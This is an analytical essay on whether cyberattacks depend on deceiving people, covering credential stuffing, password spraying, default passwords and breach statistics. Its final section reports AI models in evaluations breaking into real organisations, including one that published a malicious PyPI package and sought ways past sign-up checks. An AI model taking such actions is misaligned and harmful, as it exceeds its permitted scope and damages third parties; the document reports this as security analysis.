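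The attacker entered 14,601 accounts and exposed information about roughly 10 million people, or nearly 700 for every account. 23andMe's DNA Relatives feature let customers find people who shared some of their DNA. The attacker could use it to download information about other customers from each account he entered.

Nothing in these reports suggests that the attacker deceived a customer or got one to do anything, so the credential stuffing itself fails both the deception and influence tests. The earlier breaches that supplied the logins may have involved deception, but they were separate crimes against other companies.

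The attack passes only the weakness test, which leaves the question of whose weakness it was. The attacker could enter the 14,601 accounts this way only because those customers had reused their passwords. But almost everyone whose data the attacker took was exposed through somebody else's login, so a woman with a long, unique password could lose her data because a distant cousin had reused his.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), held 23andMe responsible and fined it £2,310,000 on 5 June 2025, after a joint investigation with its Canadian counterpart. According to the ICO's penalty record, *23andMe* (2025), the company failed to take appropriate security measures to protect 155,592 people in the UK. The infringement ran from 25 May 2018 to 31 December 2024, so the ICO considered the company's security inadequate almost five years before the attacker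 started. The ICO had originally proposed a fine of £4.59 million, according to *Cyber security* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

23andMe also missed several chances to notice the attack. ICO (2025) reports that the credential stuffing began in April 2023 and intensified in May. In July the company looked into unauthorised activity but treated it as isolated. In August someone claimed to have stolen the data of more than 10 million users, and the company dismissed the claim as a hoax. Another wave of stuffing followed in September. 23andMe began a full investigation only in October, after an employee saw the stolen data advertised for sale on Reddit.

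## Guessed passwords, factory defaults and open systems

A stranger could use Marek's password only because somebody had stolen it, and the theft began with a lie. Dana's attacker guessed the password, so that attack did not depend on phishing by the attacker or anyone else. Intruders don't depend on phishing either when they read a factory login in a manual or find a system that somebody left open.

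An attacker can guess common passwords such as "123456" without stolen data, even if lists of these passwords come from old breaches and some of those breaches involved deception. In advice on password spraying, Microsoft (2020) points out that publications print the most common passwords every year and that Wikipedia lists the top 10,000.

### Password spraying and the user's choice

Spraying avoids lockouts because it causes few failed logins on any one account, and attackers can space those failures out. Microsoft describes attackers who try one password on every username on their list, wait 30 minutes and then try the next password. At that pace, ten passwords take four and a half hours and a thousand take about three weeks.

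The attacker's chance of success depends on how many accounts there are and how common the listed passwords are. If a share p of people use a password on the attacker's list, the chance that a given account does not is 1 − p. For N accounts, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)^N

The earlier calculation for the freight company used an invented p. Measured values are hard to find, but the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has published something close. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Many Passwords Should be in a Password Blacklist?*, the agency found that 75% of the organisations in its research had passwords among the 1,000 most common, and 87% had passwords among the 10,000 most common.

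These are shares of organisations, not of accounts, so they correspond to the result of the formula. To work back to p, we have to guess how large the organisations were. If each had N accounts, p = 1 − 0.25^(1/N). The table gives p for three sizes and applies each value to the freight company's three thousand accounts.

| Accounts per organisation studied (assumed) | Share of accounts with a top-1,000 password | Chance of at least one among 3,000 accounts |
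|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.46% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.14% | 98% |
| 10,000 | 0.014% | 34% |

In the middle row, about four people at the freight company would have a listed password. An attacker would have to try all 1,000 passwords to be sure of finding them, but most attackers in Weinert's data tried about ten, so their chances would be lower. The participating organisations may not be typical, and the research is several years old.

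The formula assumes that people choose their passwords independently, which isn't quite true. Everyone at the freight company had to pick a new password in September, so several people may have thought of autumn. A company whose help desk gives every new employee the same starting password could have dozens of identical ones, while a company that blocks common passwords may have none. For the same average p, this bunching makes any particular company less likely to have a listed password, but a company that has one is likely to have several.

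The employer can also change p. Microsoft offers its customers a filter that rejects passwords on a worldwide list of common ones. Each company can add its own entries, such as the name of the local sports team.

### Midnight Blizzard and the test account

The best-documented case of password spraying happened at Microsoft. According to Microsoft (2024), a group that the company calls Midnight Blizzard used the technique in late November 2023 to get into an old test account. The US and UK governments attribute the group to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

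Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024) adds that the account did not have MFA. The group tried only a few passwords on a limited number of accounts, to avoid lockouts and detection. It also routed the attempts through household internet connections so that they didn't all come from one suspicious place. With so few accounts, the formula gives much lower odds than for the freight company. The group made up for this by continuing to guess until a password worked. Microsoft doesn't report how many accounts or guesses that took.

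The group used the test account to find an old test application that had far-reaching permissions in Microsoft's corporate systems. It used that application to give its own applications access to staff email, then read the messages of some senior leaders and of employees in the cybersecurity and legal departments. At first it was looking for what Microsoft knew about Midnight Blizzard. Microsoft's security team noticed the attack on 12 January 2024, some six or seven weeks after the password spraying began.

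In January Microsoft reported no evidence that the group had reached any source code. By March it had found that the group had used information from the stolen emails to get into some of Microsoft's source code and internal systems, according to a later company statement reproduced in *Update on Microsoft Actions Following Attack by Nation State Actor Midnight Blizzard* (Dissent, 2024).

This story has no obvious counterpart to Dana. Microsoft doesn't say who chose the guessable password for the test account, though it may have been an administrator setting up a test. The company stressed that the attack "was not the result of a vulnerability" in its products, and said its current policy would require MFA if a team set up the same test environment today. Both remarks suggest that the problem lay in how Microsoft ran its systems. The password alone would have given the group access only to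 a test environment, but the old application's permissions let it read the executives' email.

Microsoft describes the group using household connections to evade automatic blocks and alerts. Such a disguise can also deceive people, but Microsoft doesn't mention anyone who looked at the login attempts and took them for genuine ones.

### Mirai: 64 logins and 600,000 devices

A manufacturer that ships devices with a default credential makes the first bad choice for every unit at once. Mirai, a malicious program that appeared in August 2016, spread by exploiting such defaults. It scanned the internet at random for devices such as home routers and security cameras, and tried to log in to each with default usernames and passwords. An infected device then searched for others and waited for commands.

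The first version of Mirai relied entirely on a list of 64 username and password pairs to infect devices, according to *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* by Bursztein, one of the researchers who studied the botnet. Mirai infected more than 65,000 devices on its first day and had more than 600,000 at its peak that November.

Mirai's operators used the devices to flood websites with traffic. In October 2016 one such flood hit Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, and many people couldn't reach Amazon, Netflix, PayPal or Twitter. Bursztein thinks the attackers were targeting gaming platforms and disrupted the other sites incidentally.

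In November 2016 someone added to Mirai an attack on a router's remote management system, and this variant disrupted 900,000 of Deutsche Telekom's routers. The attack targeted software rather than default credentials, so it doesn't belong with Mirai's other infections.

*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) also puts the peak at 600,000 infections. It concludes that "novice malicious techniques" could take over enough cheap devices to threaten some of the best-defended targets on the internet.

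Whoever ran Mirai had no contact with the cameras' owners and no interest in them. By Herley's test, the owners had little reason to change their passwords, because doing so takes time and mostly prevents harm to Dyn and its customers. An owner who considered only their own interests might sensibly have left the password alone, which is a good reason not to leave the decision to owners.

### Water systems: a password of "1111", or none

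In November 2023 a group calling itself CyberAv3ngers began breaking into industrial controllers made by Unitronics, an Israeli company. Water utilities use these small computers to run pumps and other equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners link the group to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Their advisory *IRGC-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* (2023, updated December 2024) reports at least 75 compromised devices, including at least 34 in American water and wastewater systems.

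The controllers were reachable from the internet and had either the default password, "1111", or no password. CISA described the likely cause of one early intrusion as "poor password security and exposure to the internet". The intruders displayed an anti-Israel message on the screens and replaced the controllers' program with an empty one, so the controllers no longer worked as intended. They also renamed devices and changed settings to stop the operators from reconnecting remotely.

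The group boasted online about several attacks on Israel that never happened, according to CISA. It lied in those claims, but it carried out its real intrusions without needing to deceive anyone.

Blame is harder to assign here than with Mirai. Unitronics chose the password, but somebody at or working for each utility connected the controller to the internet and kept "1111". Other companies sell these controllers under their own brands, so that person may not have known who made it, and a utility that read a warning about Unitronics might not have realised it owned one. CISA told utilities to change the password, but its *Exploitation of Unitronics PLCs used in Water and Wastewater Systems* (2023) also refers readers to separate guidance on how manufacturers can eliminate default passwords.

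### Poland's wind and solar farms

On 29 December 2025, in cold and snowy weather, saboteurs attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. The farms kept generating electricity, but the companies that run the local grid lost contact with them and could no longer control them remotely. A month later, the *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, Poland's incident response team, concluded that the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 had stopped.

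The attackers first got in through each farm's FortiGate device, a combined firewall and VPN, and not through default credentials. The device's login page faced the internet and did not require MFA. CERT Polska couldn't establish exactly how the attackers got past it, because they wiped the devices afterwards. Some of the devices had known software flaws for long periods, and companies in the industry often use the same accounts and passwords at several sites. The attackers may have exploited a flaw or used a stolen password, which could have come from phishing, so the attack as a whole is not a proven case of intrusion without deception.

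Once inside, the attackers used default logins to reach and damage the equipment. According to CERT Polska, these defaults did not all have the same origin.

| Equipment | Why the default login worked | What the attackers did |
|---|---|---|
| Hitachi substation controllers | Nobody had replaced the default login | Installed corrupted software that made them restart endlessly |
| Mikronika substation controllers | Nobody had replaced the default login | Ran a command meant to delete every file |
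| Hitachi protection relays, at two sites | The installation hadn't followed the maker's recommendations, which would have disabled the account | Deleted files that the relays needed |
| Computers running Mikronika's control software | Whoever deployed them had set a default password | Ran a program that destroys data |
| Moxa devices that link older equipment to the network | Nobody had replaced the default login | Reset them and made them unreachable |

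Some of the control computers had a different password. The attackers, who were already inside the network, tried to break it, failed, and left those computers undamaged. The changed password was enough to save them. Real attacks rarely allow such a clear comparison, although the sites may have differed in other ways.

In its lessons from the attack for American companies, CISA described default credentials as "a vulnerability not limited to specific vendors", according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps*. The agency also urged operators to make their suppliers and installers enforce password changes. That spreads responsibility across the maker, the installer and the operator, each of whom could have removed the default.

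### An open network and the administrator's choice

On the same morning, the attackers stopped a steam turbine at a smaller Polish plant that supplies heat to 50,000 people. Staff restored it quickly and no customer lost heat or electricity, but investigators needed more than three months to work out how the attackers had got in. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, from August 2026, describes how they did it.

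The heating plant and the wind farms both had equipment on a private mobile network that a grid company ran to communicate with such sites. The network was separate from the public internet, but its settings allowed any device on it to connect to any other, so the attackers could go from a router at a wind farm to a controller at the heating plant. The controller still had its default administrator login and was also connected to the plant's internal network.

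CERT Polska calls the network's settings a misconfiguration. It surveyed organisations with similar networks and found that the same settings were common in Poland. Its *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) adds that they are probably widespread in other countries too.

The attackers probably did not defeat any person by using this connection. A burglar who creeps past a guard defeats him in a sense, because the guard was trying to keep him out. Nobody was guarding the link between the wind farm and the plant, and apparently nobody had tried to close it. The grid company's security rules for these sites required its own communication with the substation controllers to use a restricted type of connection, which makes it harder for an intruder at a farm to attack the grid company. It had no rule about who could reach the router's administration page. The attackers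 found a route that the people who set up the network had overlooked, but anyone who finds a bug in a program also finds something that its programmers overlooked.

During the attack, the plant's managers did form a false belief, first assuming that engineers from contractors doing maintenance there that day had caused the shutdown. The attackers were still in the network when the staff began to restore the equipment, so the mistake may have given them some extra time. But the managers made it more than a week after the attackers had entered the network, and there is no sign that the attackers planned it.

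The Unitronics controllers that had no password are a purer case of an open system than the heating plant, where the attackers also needed the controller's default login and a way into the wind farm. Connecting to a controller with no login involves no impersonation, unlike entering Dana's password, which is a false claim to be Dana. These intrusions pass the weakness test, since an administrator could have set a password or taken the controller off the internet. But the open controller was a latent condition in Reason's sense, which the intruder did not help create.

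For its 2026 report, Verizon measured how quickly companies' outside suppliers fixed security problems in their cloud accounts. The suppliers took almost eight months to resolve half of the problems with weak passwords and badly set permissions. They resolved half of the cases of missing or faulty MFA within a month, but only 23% of the suppliers fixed all of theirs.

In the same report, the median time to fully fix a critical software vulnerability was 43 days. The comparison is rough, because the figures cover different organisations and different kinds of problem. Still, changing a password or a permission should be quicker than installing a software update, since nobody has to write or test new code. The delay probably depends more on whether anybody notices the problem and considers it theirs to fix. A customer whose data is in a supplier's cloud account usually can't fix the settings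 at all.

### Rules that moved the duty to makers

Governments have begun to regulate default passwords. Since 29 April 2024, the UK's product security law has required makers of internet-connected consumer devices to give each unit its own password or have the buyer set one. The law would cover most of the kinds of device that Mirai infected, but it does little for water utilities and substations because it focuses on consumer products.

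The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is much broader and includes industrial equipment and software. It requires manufacturers to sell products with secure default settings, with an exception for some made-to-order products. The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024. As adopted, it requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities from 11 September 2026, and most other requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Controllers already in use will mostly stay as they are, because those requirements apply to products that reach the market after that date.

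NIST's 2025 revision of its digital identity guidelines puts the responsibility for user-chosen passwords on whoever runs the login. The service must not require particular mixtures of characters or regular password changes. It must check new passwords against a list of common and leaked ones and reject any that match. These rules are for US government systems, though other organisations often follow them. Under them, the freight company could not have made Dana choose a new password in September merely because the old one had reached a certain age, and the required check might well have rejected "Autumn2026!".

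### Whether a default password is a product defect

The British and European rules fit the view that a shared factory password is a defect in the product. Every unit has the same fault, and the manufacturer can remove it once, whereas hundreds of thousands of owners would each have to remove it themselves. Bursztein asks manufacturers to remove it. Under this view, identical attacks on a home router and an office router also count as the same, which they did not under the weakness test when only users' failings counted.

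But a law that makes manufacturers responsible doesn't prove they were at fault. Parliament could have blamed careless customers and still put the duty on manufacturers, because a few hundred companies are easier to regulate than millions of households. The Polish attack also shows that not every insecure default is a product defect. Whoever deployed the control computers chose their default password, and the protection relays would have been safe if the installers had followed the manufacturer's advice.

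Forcing the buyer to set a password doesn't always keep attackers out either. The wind farm's mobile router required a new password at the first login, and the company that installed it had set one. The attackers logged in anyway. CERT Polska couldn't find out whether they had obtained the new password or exploited a flaw in the router.

Even where "defect" is the wrong word, "gullibility" doesn't fit either. A gullible person believes too readily what other people tell them, and Mirai's operators told the camera owners nothing. Some owners may have believed that a new camera was safe to use straight out of the box. This false belief helped the attackers, but if anyone gave the owners that impression, the company that sold the camera did.

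## How breach statistics change with the definition

In its 2026 report, Verizon found a human element in 62% of more than 22,000 breaches. It recorded a social action, its category for deception, threats and similar tactics, in only 21%. Much of the difference comes from passwords that attackers stole or guessed, and from mistakes that may not have involved an attacker.

### What counts as a human element

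Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025) gives the fullest explanation of the "human element" label. A breach has a human element if a person was a "gating factor", meaning that the breach could not have gone ahead without something that person did. Examples are picking up the phone, clicking on an email and visiting a website. Verizon contrasts these breaches with attacks carried out entirely by software.

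The figure covers much more than the deception those examples suggest. DomainTools (2025), which contributed data to the report, reproduces Verizon's chart of the main components. The last column, which applies the deception test, is not part of Verizon's chart.

| Component | Share of breaches | Did an attacker deceive someone? |
|---|---|---|
| Credential abuse | 32% | Not by logging in, but perhaps earlier, to get the password |
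| Social actions | 23% | Usually |
| Errors | 14% | No |
| Malware interaction, such as opening an infected attachment | 7% | Often |

These percentages must be shares of breaches in general, although the caption on DomainTools' page describes them as shares of human element breaches. The chart covers 10,798 breaches, but only 60% of that year's 12,195 breaches, or about 7,300, involved the human element.

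The four components add up to 76%, 16 points more than the human element as a whole, so some breaches must appear in more than one, as Verizon confirms. If an attacker phishes a password and then logs in with it, the breach counts under both social actions and credential abuse. Errors rarely overlap with the other components.

If the four components cover all of the 60%, these figures put rough limits on how much of it was deception. Subtracting the errors leaves 46 points. Social actions and malware interaction account for at most 30 of those, so at least 16 points were credential abuse with no recorded trick or malicious download. Adding the errors back to those 16 gives 30 points, so at least half of the human element breaches had no recorded deception.

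Deception's true share could still be higher, because investigators may have missed some of it. If all 16 points of unexplained credential abuse began with phishing, deception would account for 46 of the 60 points, or about three quarters. If none did, and every malware interaction was also a social action, deception would account for 23 points, or 38%. Even those 23 points include some attacks that may not have deceived anyone, because a tired employee can approve a repeated login prompt without believing anything false. DomainTools reports that such prompts made up 14% of social engineering incidents.

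Both intrusions into Dana's mailbox would count towards the human element, although only the caller deceived anyone. A breach would also count if a clerk at the freight company emailed the payroll to the wrong address. The most common errors Verizon reported in 2026 were sending data to the wrong recipient, misconfiguring a system and losing a device or document.

The "human element" label can also hide differences between industries. In 2026 Verizon found a human element in 65% of breaches in finance and 68% in education, but attackers began with credential abuse in 15% of the finance breaches and 8% of the education ones. A bank and a university that compared only the first two figures might wrongly conclude that they needed the same defences.

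### How often intruders got in by deception

Verizon's count of initial access vectors, which leaves out errors and misuse by insiders, is a better starting point. In the 2026 report, 31% of the remaining breaches began with the exploitation of a software vulnerability, 16% with phishing, 13% with credential abuse and 6% with pretexting.

Phishing and pretexting both deceive people, so attackers got in by deceiving someone in about 22% of these breaches. Adding all credential abuse raises the total to 35%. Under the deception test, the right figure probably lies between the two, because some of the abused credentials came from deception and others didn't. If f is the share of abused credentials that somebody first obtained by deception, then

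share of breaches that depended on deception = 22% + 13% × f

Verizon's data doesn't give a value for f. When investigators can trace a password to a phishing email, the breach should be counted in the 16% for phishing, because the email came first. The 13% consists of breaches in which a login was the earliest step they could find. Verizon warns that some of these may have begun with phishing that nobody noticed, or that happened where the victim organisation couldn't see it. Others will have begun with a guessed password or a stolen database, which may have involved no deception.

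The value of f also depends on whose deception counts. Somebody tricked Marek into installing an infostealer, so his password raises f if deception at any step leading to the login counts, but not if only deception by the intruder and their partners counts.

The table shows the result for several values of f. The last column adds exploited vulnerabilities to the credentials that nobody obtained by deception.

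| f | Entry that depended on deception | Entry that did not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 44% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 28.5% | 37.5% |
| 0.85 | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 35% | 31% |

Among these four vectors, entry without deception was more common than entry with it, unless deception supplied at least about 85% of the abused credentials. This comparison slightly favours the last column, because some exploits work only after someone has been lured to a malicious web page.

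The figures can be added only if each breach appears under one vector. Verizon changed its method in 2025 to make the vectors "totally exclusive", and in 2026 it again counted only the first action it could determine, so adding them should be safe.

A bigger problem is that the four vectors add up to only 66%. The other 34% of breaches began in some other way, or nobody knows how they began. Some of them may also have involved deception, since Verizon treats baiting, such as a fake download page, as a separate kind of social action. The total of 20,023 breaches is close to the number left after removing errors and misuse, which suggests that the total includes breaches with an unknown start. If the other 34% resembled the rest, phishing or pretexting would have started 22 out of 66 breaches, or one in three. Adding all credential abuse would raise that share to 53%.

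None of these percentages can be subtracted from the 62%, because the human element figure covers all breaches, including errors. Verizon's percentages are also calculated from different totals, so a lower percentage can represent more breaches. Phishing and pretexting were the first step in 22% of 20,023 breaches, or about 4,400, while social actions appeared at some stage in 21% of 22,624 breaches, or about 4,750.

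### How a new label changes the numbers

The breach that began with a woman's call to the freight company's help desk would go under pretexting in Verizon's 2026 report. If she had called a year earlier, it could have gone under credential abuse, since she logged in with a password. The 2025 report listed only three initial access vectors, and pretexting was not one of them.

Credential abuse was 13% in 2026, but Verizon says it would have been 16% if pretexting had not been added as a new vector. Three of pretexting's six percentage points therefore came from credential abuse, and the other three must have come from elsewhere. This is also a little evidence about f, since at least three of the 16 points, or nearly a fifth, began with an impostor deceiving somebody. The figures don't show how much of the other 13 points also involved deception.

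The border between phishing and pretexting matters less, because moving a case between them leaves the 22% unchanged. In 2026 Verizon distinguishes them by whether the attacker is there to respond, as on a phone call or in an email exchange. An email that asks the recipient to call a number starts as phishing and becomes pretexting when someone answers.

The new label also accounts for a third of the apparent fall in credential abuse, from 22% in 2025 to 13% in 2026. Some of the remaining six percentage points may reflect changes in Verizon's sample. The number of breaches nearly doubled between the two reports, partly because Verizon collected more data in bulk on large extortion and espionage campaigns. A group that uses one software flaw against hundreds of companies can add hundreds of breaches to the exploitation category at once.

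In these figures, attackers seem to have tricked people about as often as before. Phishing stayed at about 16%, and Verizon says that pretexting was also roughly level. Exploitation of software flaws rose from 20% to 31%, while credential abuse, which often involves no trick by the intruder, fell. If attackers changed their methods, they seem to have moved from using passwords to exploiting flaws.

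Verizon published a human element figure of 68% in 2024 and lowered it to 61% a year later. It had originally classified some ransomware breaches as extortion, which it counts as a social action, because the criminals threatened to publish stolen data. It then decided that these attacks were automated and moved them back to ransomware. Security Magazine's *Verizon 2024 Data Breach Report shows the risk of the human element* (2024) explained the original 68% as insiders making errors or people falling for social engineering, and didn't mention credential abuse.

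The original classification had some basis, since a threat can pass the influence test. But the criminals made their threats only after they had the data, as in the Snowflake thefts.

In the same report, Verizon lowered its 2024 figure for credential abuse from 38% to 31% because it had begun to count each breach under only one vector.

The figure also depends on which stages of a breach it covers. In 2026 credential abuse was the first step in 13% of breaches but appeared at some stage in 39%. A breach in which an intruder exploits a firewall and then uses an administrator's password to reach other systems counts only toward the 39%. That figure is more useful to a company that wants to limit what intruders can do once inside. It can't replace the 13% in the formula, because it includes breaches in which attackers first phished the password they used, and those are already in the 22%.

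### Why other organisations get different figures

Mandiant's figures come from its own investigations. Kutscher reports that exploits were the first step in 32% of them in 2025 and voice phishing in 11%. Email phishing accounted for 6%, down from 14% a year earlier, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026). A summary of Kutscher also lists stolen credentials at 9% and "prior compromise", in which an intruder uses access someone else already gained, at 10%.

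SecurityWeek gives Mandiant's separate figures for attacks on cloud systems. The table compares them with Mandiant's overall figures and Verizon's. Verizon counts voice phishing as pretexting, and its phishing figure includes phishing by text message.

| First step | Verizon | Mandiant, all cases | Mandiant, cloud cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited vulnerability | 31% | 32% | 6% |
| Phishing (email only for Mandiant) | 16% | 6% | 15% |
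| Pretexting or voice phishing | 6% | 11% | 23% |
| Abused or stolen credentials | 13% | 9% | 16% |
| Total for phishing and pretexting | 22% | 17% | 38% |

Verizon and Mandiant agree less about exploits than the first row suggests. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, Mandiant's percentages cover only investigations where it could identify the first step, whereas Verizon's probably include breaches with an unknown start. If the unlisted third of Verizon's breaches all had unknown starts, excluding them would raise exploitation's share to 47%.

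For all of Mandiant's cases, the formula becomes 17% + 9% × f, which ranges from 17% to 26%. Prior compromise could add up to ten more percentage points, depending on how the first intruder got in.

The most common method of attack depends on the system under attack. Across all of Mandiant's cases, exploits were nearly twice as common as phishing of both kinds, but in cloud cases phishing was more than six times as common as exploits. SecurityWeek attributes much of the voice phishing to two criminal groups, ShinyHunters and Scattered Spider, so a few busy groups may have affected the percentages considerably. Another reason may be that cloud providers maintain much of the software themselves, which leaves attackers with fewer neglected servers to exploit and more reason to go after people's logins.

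Unit 42, the threat research and incident response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that more than a third of its cases over a year began with social engineering, about twice Mandiant's 17%. The two firms have different clients and may define social engineering differently, so both figures could be accurate.

Kutscher also writes that "the vast majority of successful intrusions still stem from human and systemic failures". An unpatched server is also such a failure, so the claim is about weakness rather than deception.

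### The claim that over 90% of attacks are social engineering

Some published figures are far higher than these. The best known is that 98% of cyberattacks involve social engineering. *SEAtech*, a review of deception techniques (Chapagain, Dhakal and colleagues, 2024), states this figure three times and cites a different source each time. It also states that only 3% of attacks rely solely on technical exploits. The two categories don't overlap, so their shares should not add up to more than 100%, but they add up to 101%.

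One of their three sources is Firewall Times' *30 Social Engineering Statistics* (2023), which credits the figure to PurpleSec, a security company. PurpleSec gives the figure as "over 98%" on a page advertising a service that tests whether a client's employees fall for tricks. The sentence cites no study and doesn't specify which attacks the figure covers.

The figure had been circulating for years by then. In January 2021, Stu Sjouwerman of KnowBe4, which sells security awareness training, repeated it from PurpleSec in *Social Engineering is a Core Element of Nearly Every Cyber Attack*. Sjouwerman wrote that 98% of attacks "rely on" social engineering, whereas PurpleSec's page uses "involved in". The difference matters because an attack that includes phishing emails but succeeds through a software flaw involves social engineering without relying on it.

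An infographic by Infosec (2021) on a university's website also uses "rely on" and links to PurpleSec. It includes the statistic that 85% of breaches involved a human element. If that is right, 98% of breaches can't have relied on social engineering, so the two figures are compatible only if "attacks" is a much broader category than breaches.

In October 2021, *90% of All Cyber Attacks on Organizations Involve Social Engineering* (Sjouwerman, 2021) gave a lower figure with a clearer source, a quarterly report by the security firm Positive Technologies. The other numbers Sjouwerman quotes don't explain how the report reached 90%. He writes that 73% of attacks involved malware and gives 58% for delivery by email. Malware sent by email would account for 58% of attacks if that figure covers all attacks, or 42% if it covers only those with malware. Other kinds of phishing would have to make up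 the rest of the 90%.

The best support for a figure above 90% comes from Proofpoint, which sells email security. According to Security Magazine, Proofpoint reported in 2019 that more than 99% of the threats it observed needed a person to do something, such as open a file or follow a link. That figure is plausible, because a malicious email can rarely do anything until somebody opens it or clicks on something. But because Proofpoint filters email, it sees few of the attacks that go straight to a server, such as password spraying or firewall exploits.

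Proofpoint also counted threats, most of which presumably failed. Verizon's 2026 report draws on about 3.7 billion attacks recorded by email filters, compared with some 22,000 breaches. In simulated phishing campaigns, the median share of recipients who clicked was 1.4%. Phishing can therefore make up most of the attempts counted and still be the first step in only 16% of the breaches in Verizon's data.

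KnowBe4's *Social Engineering Is the Number One Cybersecurity Problem by Far* puts social engineering's share of successful breaches at 70% to 90%. Its author tracked thousands of cases from the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a public database of breaches, and worked out how they happened. He acknowledges that estimates range from 40% to over 90% depending on the source.

Social engineering's share also depends on whether breaches or stolen records are counted. KnowBe4's *Social Engineering & Phishing Cause 70-90% of Malicious Breaches* reports a lower share for stolen records, because some of the largest thefts, such as the one at the credit agency Equifax, began with unpatched software. It describes its estimate as probably too low, since ordinary malware infections rarely appear in breach databases. But it attributes those infections to unpatched software as well as social engineering,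 so including them wouldn't necessarily raise social engineering's share.

In Verizon's 2026 figures, attackers started by exploiting a vulnerability in 31% of the breaches that weren't errors or misuse. At most 69% could therefore have begun with deception, even if it was behind every other breach, including the third of breaches with no listed vector. Reaching 98% would require counting most of the exploited software flaws as social engineering too, which only the weakness test allows.

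## How AI systems and AI-assisted attackers have got in

In 2026 AI systems broke into the computers of several real organisations during tests of their hacking skills. In the four incidents Anthropic disclosed, they apparently got in without deceiving anybody. In a British government test, an AI agent invented several people to persuade a software maintainer to accept its code, but the maintainer refused. Outside the tests, a criminal with modest skills used commercial AI services in a campaign that broke into more than 600 firewalls, mostly through weak passwords.

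### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tests their hacking skills before releasing them. Many tests are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden data. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and published the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In six of those runs, models had broken into three real organisations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access.

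The models used "basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and unauthenticated endpoints". An unauthenticated endpoint is an address where a program answers requests without checking who sent them, so it resembles the water controllers that had no password.

In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which happened in January in a set of runs that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' work. It used Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

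| Model | What let it in | Did it deceive a person? | Did it change what a person did? | Could someone's care have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, in four runs against one company | Vulnerabilities that Anthropic doesn't describe in detail | No sign of it | No sign of it | Probably |
| Mythos 5 | Credentials leaked by a security company's scanner, which had installed the model's malicious software | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |
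| An internal research model | Credentials on an exposed page, and SQL injection | No sign of it | No sign of it | Yes |
| An early version of Opus 4.6 | A password in a file, which gave it administrator access | No sign of it | No sign of it | Yes |

Anthropic doesn't say which organisation had the weak passwords. If the passwords were like Dana's, the model did what her attacker did, which would be social engineering only under the weakness test.

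The internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets before it got into one company's application. A debugging page was open to the internet, which is a misconfiguration. The model also used SQL injection, which exploits a programmer's mistake, so the break-in was partly an attack on faulty software.

The early version of Opus 4.6 was already on a third party's machine when it found the password, so the password may have extended a break-in that began some other way. Somebody had saved the password in a file, so the model didn't have to ask anyone for it.

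Anthropic doesn't report any model contacting the staff of these organisations. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed the activity.

### Whether the malicious package fooled anyone

The Mythos 5 incident is harder to classify, because the model left something for others to pick up, like the researchers who scattered USB drives around a campus. During the exercise, it read instructions for a fictional company's staff to install a package from PyPI, a public registry of Python software. No such package existed, so the model published a malicious one under that name. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these, a security company's scanner, leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into the company's database.

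In September Anthropic wrote that it believed all 15 systems belonged to security vendors, who deliberately install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malicious code. Its July account had identified only one of the 15 as a scanner, which left open the possibility that the other 14 belonged to developers who had been deceived into thinking the package was genuine, much as Marek was deceived by the fake photo editor.

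If Anthropic is right about the 15 systems, the package probably deceived nobody, because a scanner has no beliefs and its owners run it expecting some packages to be malicious. The package probably didn't change what anyone did either, unless an employee started one of the scans by hand. The case still passes the weakness test, because a more careful vendor would have kept working credentials away from the software it was checking.

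Anthropic wrote in July that the vendor's scanner seemed to treat packages from PyPI as safe to install. If that reflected an engineer's belief, the engineer held it before the package existed, so Mythos 5 didn't cause it. This is a reason to doubt that the model deceived the vendor through its scanner in the way Fleetpro may have deceived Renault through its order desk.

NIST's simplest definition of social engineering includes attempts, so what the model was trying to do has to be considered separately. Anthropic's two accounts differ on who was supposed to install the package. According to the July account, the fictional company's systems would install it automatically, while the September account mentions one of the company's users. If the September account is right, the model was trying to trick a user, but that user was part of the exercise and probably not a person.

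The model spent most of the run getting the package published. It needed a PyPI account, which required an email address. It tried many email providers, looked for a phone number to get past their checks and tried to find money to pay for one. Eventually it found a free provider that PyPI hadn't blocked. Any false details it entered went to registration pages, and Anthropic doesn't report that a person read them.

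### How much the test runs can show

All seven runs began with an instruction to break into something, so they can't show whether a model would start an intrusion unprompted, as a takeover attempt would require. The models also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds when it releases them.

The exercises may also have favoured technical methods, because each gave the model a machine to attack and probably few people to phone or email. Four incidents are also too few to show that AI systems usually get in through bad passwords and open pages. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* describes another test in July, in which Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 exploited a vulnerability in a real website and altered its database.

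The July review doesn't show how often a model attacks a real system when it can. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the total covers every run in which Anthropic thought a model could have obtained internet access, and many of those models may never have reached a real system.

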